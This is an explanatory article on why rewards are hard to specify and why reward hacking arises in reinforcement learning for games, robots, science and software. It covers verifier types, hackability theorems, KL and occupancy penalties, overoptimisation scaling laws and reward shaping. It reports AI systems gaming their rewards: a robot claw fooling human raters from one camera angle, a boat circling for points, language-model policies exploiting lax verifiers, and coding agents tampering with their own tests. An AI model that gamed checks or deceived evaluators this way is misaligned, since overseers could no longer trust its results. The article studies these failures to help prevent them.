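# Why rewards are hard to specify for robots, science and software, and why reward hacking is common there

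## From game scores to open-ended tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more frequent. Researchers have used this method to train programs that beat the best humans at Go and poker, controllers for robots, and language models that write software and prove theorems.

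Training increases whatever the reward measures. In a board game, the reward can measure exactly what the designers want, which is a win. For a robot, a drug molecule, a research project or a piece of software, it is almost always a proxy reward, a computable score that training uses in place of the true objective. The true objective is what the designers want done, whether or not anyone can measure it. Training often finds behaviour that raises the proxy reward but leaves the task undone, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming.

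### How a reward changes a policy

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions, and is now usually a neural network. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in AI systems, uses the example of a home-cleaning robot that earns positive reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. A rollout is one complete attempt, with all its actions and results. The verifier is whatever turns the rollout into a reward, and may be a few lines of code or a person watching a video.

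For language models, the verifier is now often a program that checks each answer. According to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has driven recent progress in models that reason at length before answering.

The experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a common method to update the policy. The policy attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts. Suppose there are eight attempts, and each reward *r* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The algorithm gives each attempt an "advantage" of (*r* − *m*)/*s*, where *m* is the average of the eight rewards and *s* is their standard deviation. If two attempts pass, *m* is 0.25 and *s* is about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each fail about −0.58. The update then makes the actions in the passing attempts more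 likely and the actions in the failing ones less likely.

That arithmetic does not refer to the task. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy does not change. The policy therefore learns nothing from a problem it never solves, or from one on which every attempt passes, even if some of the passes are undeserved.

### Go, and tasks unlike Go

Go suits this method unusually well. The true objective is to win, and a reward of 1 for a win captures it exactly. The rules determine the legal moves in every position and when the game ends, so a program can identify the winner exactly, with very little computation, as often as training requires. The system also trains on the same game it will later play, because a simulated board includes everything that matters in Go.

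Under such a reward, strange behaviour is welcome. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a now famous move, Move 37, on the fifth line of the board, although convention allowed that kind of move only on the third or fourth. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, as recalling that players suspected the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and human players have since adopted ideas of this kind. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare Move 37 with the behaviour of a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. Both solutions surprised the designers, but only AlphaGo's came from a correct specification. Krakovna and colleagues concede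 that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart.

In robotics, the training environment usually differs from the one where the robot will work. Training on real robots is slow and breaks them, so engineers train policies in a simulator, a simplified model of the physical world. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute such cases to false assumptions about the simulator's physics, typically about details the designers hadn't considered. Designers can also make false assumptions about real tasks. Their example is a traffic-routing system whose designers assumed that the routing infrastructure had no security holes.

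Science often lacks a test that is both exact and easy to run. Developers cannot reward a system that designs clinical trials for a trial's outcome, because the trial has not happened yet, and running it is the expensive step that the system's prediction should inform. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, point out that a reviewer of such a system can confirm that the evidence it cites exists and that its reasoning has no obvious fallacy, but cannot confirm that its conclusion is correct.

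Software tasks lack a complete set of rules. Nobody writes down everything that a payroll program must do and must never do. Developers write tests instead, and each test checks the program only on the inputs it covers. A program that handles the tested inputs correctly and gets all the others wrong will still pass.

### Verifiers from exact to loose

A false positive is a failed attempt that the verifier scores as a success. Verifiers differ mainly in how easily a policy can produce false positives.

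| Verifier | What a pass establishes | How a failed attempt can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Game result | The player won under the rules | The game program has a bug |
| Formal proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | The program is wrong on other inputs |
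| Predictive model | The attempt resembles others that did well in the model's data | The attempt lies outside that data, where the prediction is wrong |
| Judge (a language model that grades attempts, often against a written checklist, or rubric) | The judge rated the attempt highly | The attempt has features that the judge overrates, such as length |
| Human opinion | A person was satisfied | The person could not see the failure |

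Ding and colleagues similarly rank the checks available to research agents by how hard it is for a system to pass each one without being correct. They place expert human judgment above a language model's opinion, so the last two rows could swap when the person is an expert with time to look. A hurried person with a poor view is a much weaker check. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, people watched a simulated claw from a single camera angle and judged whether it had grasped an object. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

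The largest drop in the table comes between unit tests and predictive models. When a unit test fails to run, the failure is visible, but a learned model returns a number for any input, with no visible sign that its errors grow as inputs move away from its training data. Ha and Schmidhuber ran into this problem in 2018, when they trained a policy inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom. The policy found ways of moving that kept the imitation monsters from ever firing, which doesn't work in the real game. Reward models, which are learned models that supply the reward by predicting how good an attempt is, have the same weakness.

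A judge can be tested by comparing its verdicts with those of better judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for two judges on medical and science questions. The weaker, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of a reference panel 76 to 82 percent of the time, and the stronger, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed 92 percent of the time. When the weaker judge supplied the reward, its scores rose sharply during training, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. Using the stronger judge reduced the hacking but did not end it. The panel was a held-out check, a measurement that the agent neither sees nor trains on. Without it, the weaker judge's rising scores would have looked like progress.

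### Proof checkers and the mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is the open-ended field that comes closest to Go. A proof assistant such as Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, no matter how the proof was found.

On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean code. Nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the argument from end to end (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, still certified the proof within a day, after several independently written checkers had accepted it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean community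 blog, 2026). Earlier that autumn, Anthropic had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and OpenAI had released its Navier–Stokes result with a full Lean version. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), mathematicians now use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before they have written it up for readers.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. This was a small worry for the Riemann hypothesis because Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), sixteen months before the proof, and experts had vetted the version in Mathlib. Two separate tools also confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that version exactly.

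Formal statements of less famous problems are more often wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes an open collection of 7,559 formal statements kept by Google DeepMind and its collaborators. Contributors have so far repaired 291 that did not capture the intended mathematics, and an audit of a 100-statement sample found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Four of those were unprovable as written. Three were weaker than the real claim, which is more dangerous because a valid proof could then count as success on a problem it had not solved. AI checking does not reliably catch such errors. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistical learning theory, three false statements survived repeated self-checks by the AI. The agent kept failing to finish the proofs and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples.

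Even so, the weak point in mathematics is one statement and the definitions it relies on, which are short enough for people to read before anyone attempts a proof. Research briefs and feature requests don't contain a comparably short specification that people can check in advance.

### What counts as reward hacking

An agent hacks its reward when it earns a high proxy reward through behaviour that fails the true objective. Theorists have a stricter mathematical definition of when a proxy can be hacked, but this one is enough to distinguish hacking from other kinds of failure.

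A toy task from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* illustrates the separation. The prompt gives six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair of digits, such as 1 with 12 and 2 with 21. The correct answer has twelve digits, but the verifier is designed to check only the last two.

A model that cannot apply the rule will often get the last pair wrong and earn no reward, which is the correct result. A model that works through all six digits but slips on the third still earns full reward. The verifier has produced a false positive, but the slip was a mistake rather than a strategy for passing. A model that gets the last pair right and fills the other ten places arbitrarily is reward hacking.

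A single rollout may not show whether an error is an honest mistake or a hack, but many rollouts will. Honest mistakes are as likely on the last pair as on any other, while the hacking model's errors can fall on any pair except the last, the one the verifier checks. Training can also turn a model that makes honest mistakes into one that hacks. Correct answers and hacks earn the same reward here, so the update doesn't favor correct answers, and the shortcut is easier to learn.

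The definition of reward hacking does not require intent. An agent can hack a reward without any representation of what its designers wanted, as agents did in most of the early examples in games and robotics.

### Flawed scores and flawed environments

Even a game's own points can be a poor proxy for its goal. The standard example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most players take the goal to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, and used it as the reward.

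Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race. It still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

CoastRunners has every property that makes Go convenient: complete rules, an exact score that the game computes automatically, and a training environment identical to the real game. But the score measures targets hit rather than progress along the route. Dharna and colleagues add that nobody could have found this fault by reading the reward alone. Rewarding targets along a route looks like a sensible way to encourage following it, and fails only where the targets reappear and a lagoon gives the boat room to circle.

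Rewarding only the finish would have closed this loophole but made learning harder. A reward given only on success is called sparse, while one that also credits steps along the way is called dense. With a sparse reward, an untrained policy may never reach a distant goal by chance, and a batch of attempts that all score zero produces no update. The dungeon game NetHack is an extreme case. Winning means retrieving an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface, which agents manage so rarely that a reward for it gives them nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore use the game's score, which also counts monsters killed and gold collected. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters there instead of trying to go deeper. Designers of such intermediate rewards, known as shaping rewards, constantly have to balance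 making the task learnable against the risk that agents will collect these rewards without pursuing the goal.

In all these cases the agent followed the environment's intended rules, and the fault was in the score. Agents can also exploit faults in the environment when the score is sound. OpenAI researchers trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, and the reward for hiding or finding matched what the researchers wanted. But the simulator let agents move themselves without touching the ground, so the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to push ramps through the walls of the arena.

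The distinction matters mostly for choosing a fix, since a bad score needs a new reward and a bad environment needs a bug fix or an explicit constraint. But the two are not always easy to separate. In the first version of hide-and-seek, the arena had no edge, and the hiders won by grabbing a wall and running away with it forever. The researchers changed both the environment and the reward, adding a boundary around the arena and a penalty for leaving it.

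## Why optimisation widens the gap between score and goal

A flawed score can be a good guide to performance until someone optimises it. In CoastRunners, a high score probably goes with good racing among people trying to win, but it did not for the agent that OpenAI trained on the score. This pattern is known as Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Charles Goodhart wrote about it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy.

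A designer cannot use Goodhart's law to predict which flawed scores will fail, how much optimisation they can withstand, or how bad the result will be. Theorems and experiments have since answered parts of each question, and the answers vary more than the law implies.

### When a proxy is hackable

The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let *J*(π) be the value of a policy π, meaning the total reward it earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

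*J*proxy(π′) > *J*proxy(π) and *J*true(π′) < *J*true(π).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no switch does this, the two rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1, and the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. This proxy is incomplete but unhackable, because the robot can never raise its score by switching to a choice of rooms the owner values less. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. Roughly, a designer can leave out details if together they matter no more than any single detail that stays in.

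The first proxy is safe only because the robot never acts at random. If it could, it might follow either of two policies. One is to always clean only the kitchen, which is worth 1 to the owner but earns 0 from the proxy. The other is to toss a coin and clean the attic on heads, which averages 0.5 in both true reward and proxy reward. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen to tossing the coin raises the proxy reward but halves the true reward.

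Skalse and colleagues prove that every useful proxy is hackable. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, or if one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

The proof relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of rewards. The reward for each action in each state is weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting less. Each policy is a point in a space of these visit counts, and each reward function is a direction in which value increases. If two reward functions point in different directions, then from any point with room around it, some small step raises value under one and lowers it under the other. A policy has that room if its action probabilities can shift slightly. Excluding bad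 policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem still holds among policies close to the best proxy score. It also holds among nearly deterministic policies.

The opposite holds for a finite set of policies. Whatever the true reward, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. A finite set has gaps between its points, so one can rotate the true reward's direction until two policies tie, and stop before any pair reverses order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the small correction that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. The theorem guarantees that an unhackable proxy exists, but the designer may have written a different one. A neural network also adjusts its action probabilities continuously, so the result for stochastic policies is usually the relevant one.

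The 2026 paper extends the theory to simulators. Over large enough sets of policies, a simulator that doesn't reproduce the real ranking must rank some worse policy above a better one, unless it rates all policies as equally good. Even a finite set of policies doesn't generally guarantee that a simulator can avoid this error.

### Hackable does not mean hacked

Many writers take these results to show that reward hacking is inevitable. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, cites Skalse and colleagues when it calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective". *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) concludes more modestly that exploits exist for any non-trivial proxy. This conclusion nearly matches the theorem, but it leaves out the exception for equivalent proxies, which are safe.

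The Qwen Team's version does not follow from the theorem, which is about whether a bad change of policy exists somewhere in the set. The theorem involves no training algorithm or starting point, so it does not show how likely training is to make that change. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

Their definition also counts some pairs of proxy and true rewards that are no cause for concern. A dishwashing reward is hackable just because an agent could in principle solve climate change instead of washing dishes, which would earn a low proxy reward and a very high true one. The definition also treats a negligible fall in true reward the same as a disastrous one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy is hackable is not enough to predict whether the policy trained on it will do good or harm.

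Training on a flawed reward does not always lead to reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite a study in which Pan and colleagues wrote deliberately flawed rewards for several environments, and training produced reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a theoretical analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select among a model's outputs. Depending on the conditions, the true reward may rise throughout as optimisation increases, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

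The theorem does mean that nobody can write a simplified reward and prove that every improvement in it, by any stochastic policy, is harmless. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must prevent hacking by restricting the available policies or limiting how far optimisation goes.

### What a KL penalty does

The usual limit on optimisation is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the policy's starting behaviour. Let *p*₀(*x*) be the probability of an outcome *x* before training and *p*(*x*) its probability afterwards. The KL divergence between them is the sum of *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*)) over all outcomes. It is zero when nothing has changed, and it grows as the policy favours outcomes that used to be rare. With a penalty of strength β, training maximises

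Σ *p*(*x*) *r*(*x*) − β Σ *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*)).

At the maximum, shifting a sliver of probability from one outcome to another cannot help. Adding probability to *x* changes the total at the rate *r*(*x*) − β log(*p*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*)) − β, so this rate must be the same for every outcome. Solving for *p*(*x*) gives

*p*(*x*) = *p*₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(*r*/β), so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. As β falls, an outcome becomes more common for as long as its reward is above the policy's current average.

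In an invented example, an attempt at a task can end in success, in a look-alike failure that the verifier mistakes for something close to success, or in plain failure. Before training, 20 percent of attempts are successes, 15 percent are look-alike failures and 65 percent are plain failures. Success earns a reward of 0.80 and plain failure earns 0.20. The table gives the percentages of success, look-alike failure and plain failure after training, for two possible look-alike rewards.

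| Penalty β | Look-alikes earn 0.75 | Look-alikes earn 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 / 15 / 65 | 20 / 15 / 65 |
| 1 | 29 / 20 / 51 | 28 / 22 / 50 |
| 0.3 | 48 / 31 / 21 | 43 / 38 / 19 |
| 0.1 | 68 / 31 / 1 | 45 / 55 / 0 |
| 0.02 | 94 / 6 / 0 | 10 / 90 / 0 |

In the first version, the verifier correctly ranks success above look-alikes. But at β = 0.3 the shares of both have more than doubled, and plain failures have become less common, because both score far above the starting average of about 0.40. A developer who watched only the success rate would see it rise from 20 to 48 percent and might miss that nearly a third of attempts are now look-alikes. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the same formula to explain why a robot they trained to open one drawer also opened the wrong drawer more often.

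This version also shows that a hackable proxy need not be hacked. The proxy is hackable because a policy that always produces look-alikes earns 0.75, while one that succeeds half the time and plainly fails the other half earns only 0.50. But success earns the highest reward, so the optimal policy succeeds more often each time β is lowered, and this training never moves to a policy that scores higher but succeeds less often.

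In the second version, look-alikes earn slightly more than successes. Weak optimisation still helps, and the success rate peaks at about 48 percent near β = 0.16. As β falls further, the average reward rises above the 0.80 that a success earns, and look-alikes begin to replace successes. At β = 0.02 the success rate has fallen to 10 percent, half its starting value, although the average proxy reward has roughly doubled to 0.85.

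Whether a developer should loosen or tighten the penalty therefore depends on a difference of 0.10 in the reward for one kind of failure. The two versions look much alike at β = 0.3, so early training results won't reliably show which one the developer has.

The formula describes the optimal policy, which real training may not reach. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that the policy can stall near a bad output with a mediocre reward if that output starts out more common than the best one and earns more than the average. The formula also gives zero probability to anything the starting policy never does, but Luo and colleagues observed that fine-tuning a full robot policy creates new behaviour. They treat the formula as a first approximation in that case.

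### Measured overoptimisation

The rise and collapse in the second version had already appeared in experiments with language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how far one can optimise against a reward model before the true reward falls. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold model's score.

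They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n* sampling, involves no further training of the policy: it generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

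*R* = *d*(*a* − *b d*) for best-of-*n*, and *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the proxy model. Under the best-of-*n* formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller *b*, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

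Gao and colleagues explain the two constants using Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects. In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, so optimisation partly selects for noise that happens to be high. If the true reward and the noise have bell-shaped distributions with equal variance, each gain of 2 in the proxy brings an expected gain of 1 in the true reward. The true reward grows more slowly than the proxy but never falls, so this kind of error can lower *a* but cannot produce the collapse.

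Gao and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the extremal kind, where optimisation pushes the policy outside the proxy's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. In the causal kind, a feature such as length accompanies quality only because informative answers tend to be long, so adding length alone doesn't improve an answer. The models of 2022 were not capable of the adversarial kind, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might break down once it appeared. Coding agents that tamper with their own tests now come close to it.

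In the same experiment, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It kept the policy nearer its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this could depend on their training settings. Their gold model was also only a stand-in, so the curves leave out any gap between the labels and what people want.

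Some methods train a language model directly on preference data, with no separate reward model to exploit. They still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits their curves well when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of *N* random answers then lies about σ√(2 log *N*) above the average, and choosing it costs about log *N* in KL divergence. With a KL budget of *K*, the gain therefore cannot exceed σ√(2*K*). The data impose a second ceiling. A set of *M* comparisons covers at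 most 2*M* answers and contains no information about the rest. Together these give

gain ≤ σ√(2 min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*))),

where *p* is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller budget wastes what the data could teach, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score at each data size closely followed the predicted curve. Across that range, 500 times more data raises the theoretical ceiling by only about 40 percent.

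### Hacking as a broken correlation

Under the strict definition of hackability, almost every proxy is hackable, including many that work. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition closer to how designers choose rewards. A designer has some ordinary behaviour in mind and picks a score that correlates with good results under that behaviour. In a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars, average speed looks like a sensible proxy for short commutes, because among human drivers faster traffic means shorter commutes.

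Laidlaw and colleagues call this ordinary behaviour the base policy. A score is a proxy if its correlation *r* with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the traffic simulator, the trained cars blocked the highway's on-ramps. Highway traffic sped up, which raised the average speed, but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation the designer relied on did not cover it.

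The second version of the invented task meets the definition of hacking. Before training, the correlation between the proxy reward and success is about 0.64. At β = 0.02, almost every attempt is either a success or a look-alike failure, and the look-alikes get a higher proxy reward, so the correlation is close to −1. Success has also fallen below its starting rate. In the first version, success never falls, so this isn't hacking under the definition, even when look-alike failures have doubled. A developer who cares about a particular kind of failure therefore has to count it separately.

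The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure the gain in each reward over the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)].

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions it visits, has moved from the base policy's. If *r* is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1.5 and χ² is 4, the true reward has risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 9 instead, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

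This suggests penalising χ² on the occupancy measure, whereas the usual KL penalty applies to the probabilities of individual actions. Small changes in actions can lead to very different states. In a simulator of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. χ² also penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy much more steeply than KL does.

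Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in several environments. The table shows the true reward in three of them. Higher (less negative) values are better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
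| Proxy, χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, every policy did far worse than the base policy. The standard KL penalty prevented this but brought almost no improvement in two of the three environments. The occupancy penalty helped in all three, though in pandemic policy it recovered little of the possible gain. These figures somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work, because they use the best penalty strength in each case, and finding it requires measuring the true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent, and χ² did only slightly better than KL. The difference between action and occupancy penalties should matter more for agents that take many steps.

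Later papers have built on this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a method for correcting rewards avoids hacking in this sense. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward, so that the policy cannot gain by exploiting the flaws of just one.

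### Tasks that a reward cannot express

The argument so far assumes that a correct reward exists, even if nobody can write it down. That assumption can fail for Markov rewards, the kind used in standard reinforcement learning, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no Markov reward that captures them.

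One example is an agent on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four constant policies better than all others. A smaller example with two states and two actions shows why. The agent must use a different action in each state. If a reward makes both ways of doing so optimal, then each action is optimal in each state, because one of the two policies uses it there. Using the same action in both states is therefore optimal too, which the task forbids.

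Programmers face similar requirements when a project allows either of two naming styles but not a mixture. A reward that scores each line without access to the earlier ones cannot enforce this. The designer can fix this by including the relevant history in the state or by grading the finished work as a whole. A language model's state normally includes all the text so far, so this limit matters less for language models than for a robot that acts on its latest camera image. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a small, fully described environment, or show that none exists.

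### Whether reward states a goal

In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner objects to the idea that a reward function expresses a goal. Turner argues instead that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". On this account, rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever internal processes led it to recognise, seek and pick up rubbish. The trained robot need not value reward, and it has not adopted the reward function as a ranking of outcomes.

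The update rule for language models supports part of this, since it only strengthens or weakens actions in attempts the policy has already made. A loophole that no attempt has used is not reinforced, however high its reward would be. This is another reason a hackable proxy may go unhacked, and why the starting policy matters so much.

Reward hacking requires no intent, so the objection does not make it any less likely once a policy has found a hack by chance. But the objection is a reason not to explain every hack as the work of an agent that wants a high score.

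According to the forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The case is clearest for programs that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. For a trained neural network, experiments could test the question, because the two accounts predict different behaviour when a new loophole appears. An agent with reinforced habits would exploit the loophole only if it resembled something that had earned reward before, while an agent that pursued reward itself would look for it.

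## Robot rewards written by hand

The arm that flipped a red Lego block instead of stacking it came from a DeepMind experiment. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The simplest reward they tried was 1 for every time step in which the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise. This reward describes the task accurately, but the arm never learned from it because random movements almost never grasp a brick and then stack it.

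Popov and colleagues therefore added rewards for steps along the way. Each row of the table keeps the rewards from the rows above it.

| Reward at each time step | What the arm learned |
|---|---|
| 1 for stacked bricks | No progress |
| 0.25 for a lifted brick | To grasp, slowly |
| 0.125 for fingers close to the brick | To grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
| Amounts that grow as the fingers near the brick, and as the held brick nears the other one | The whole task |

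The added rewards also created new ways to fail. In one version, the researchers calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, that point was on the bottom face, so the arm could raise it by turning the brick over instead of grasping it. In another failure, the arm picked the brick up in a way that made stacking impossible. In a third, it would not let go, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Even if stacking earns more reward in the long run, an arm that lets go slightly too early loses the grasping reward and gains nothing, so training discourages letting go, which the task requires.

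According to Krakovna and colleagues, a fuller description of a stacked block would require the red block's bottom face to be high off the floor, its top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A designer who forgets one of these conditions may not notice until a policy exploits the omission.

Dense rewards often work, especially on shorter tasks. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018), a real robot arm that already held a Lego block learned in under two hours to press it onto another. Its reward included extra terms for accuracy near the end and for downward force.

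### Shaping that keeps the best policy

Adding rewards to speed up learning can encourage a robot to avoid its goal, although some ways of adding them are provably safe. Suppose a robot in a corridor starts three steps from its goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the attempt, which otherwise lasts 100 steps. To speed up learning, the designer adds a reward of 1 for each step toward the goal and nothing for a step away. The robot gets 13 in total if it walks straight to the goal, but 50 if it paces back and forth without reaching it, because it gets 1 every two steps.

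In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, 2016).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. A move from *s* to *s*′ then earns an extra reward of

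*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ, the discount factor, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal and let γ be 1. A step nearer now earns 1 and a step away costs 1, so any loop adds up to zero.

The same cancellation happens on every route. Over *n* steps, the extra rewards, each discounted for its delay, add up to

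γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer also sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt can end, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. In the corridor that is 3, for a robot that walks straight to the goal and for one that paces until time runs out. Every policy's value shifts by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. This makes the shaped reward one of the equivalent proxies that Skalse and colleagues' theorem exempts from hacking.

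Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who makes such a change therefore needs further knowledge of the environment to justify it.

The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a guess. Wiewiora (2011) proves that, for several learning algorithms, adding potential-based rewards leads to exactly the same updates as starting with the potential as the initial estimate of each state's value. How much this kind of shaping speeds up learning therefore depends on how good the guess is. On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in learning speed over ordinary shaping, but the potential-based terms were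 much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them, which saves some tuning.

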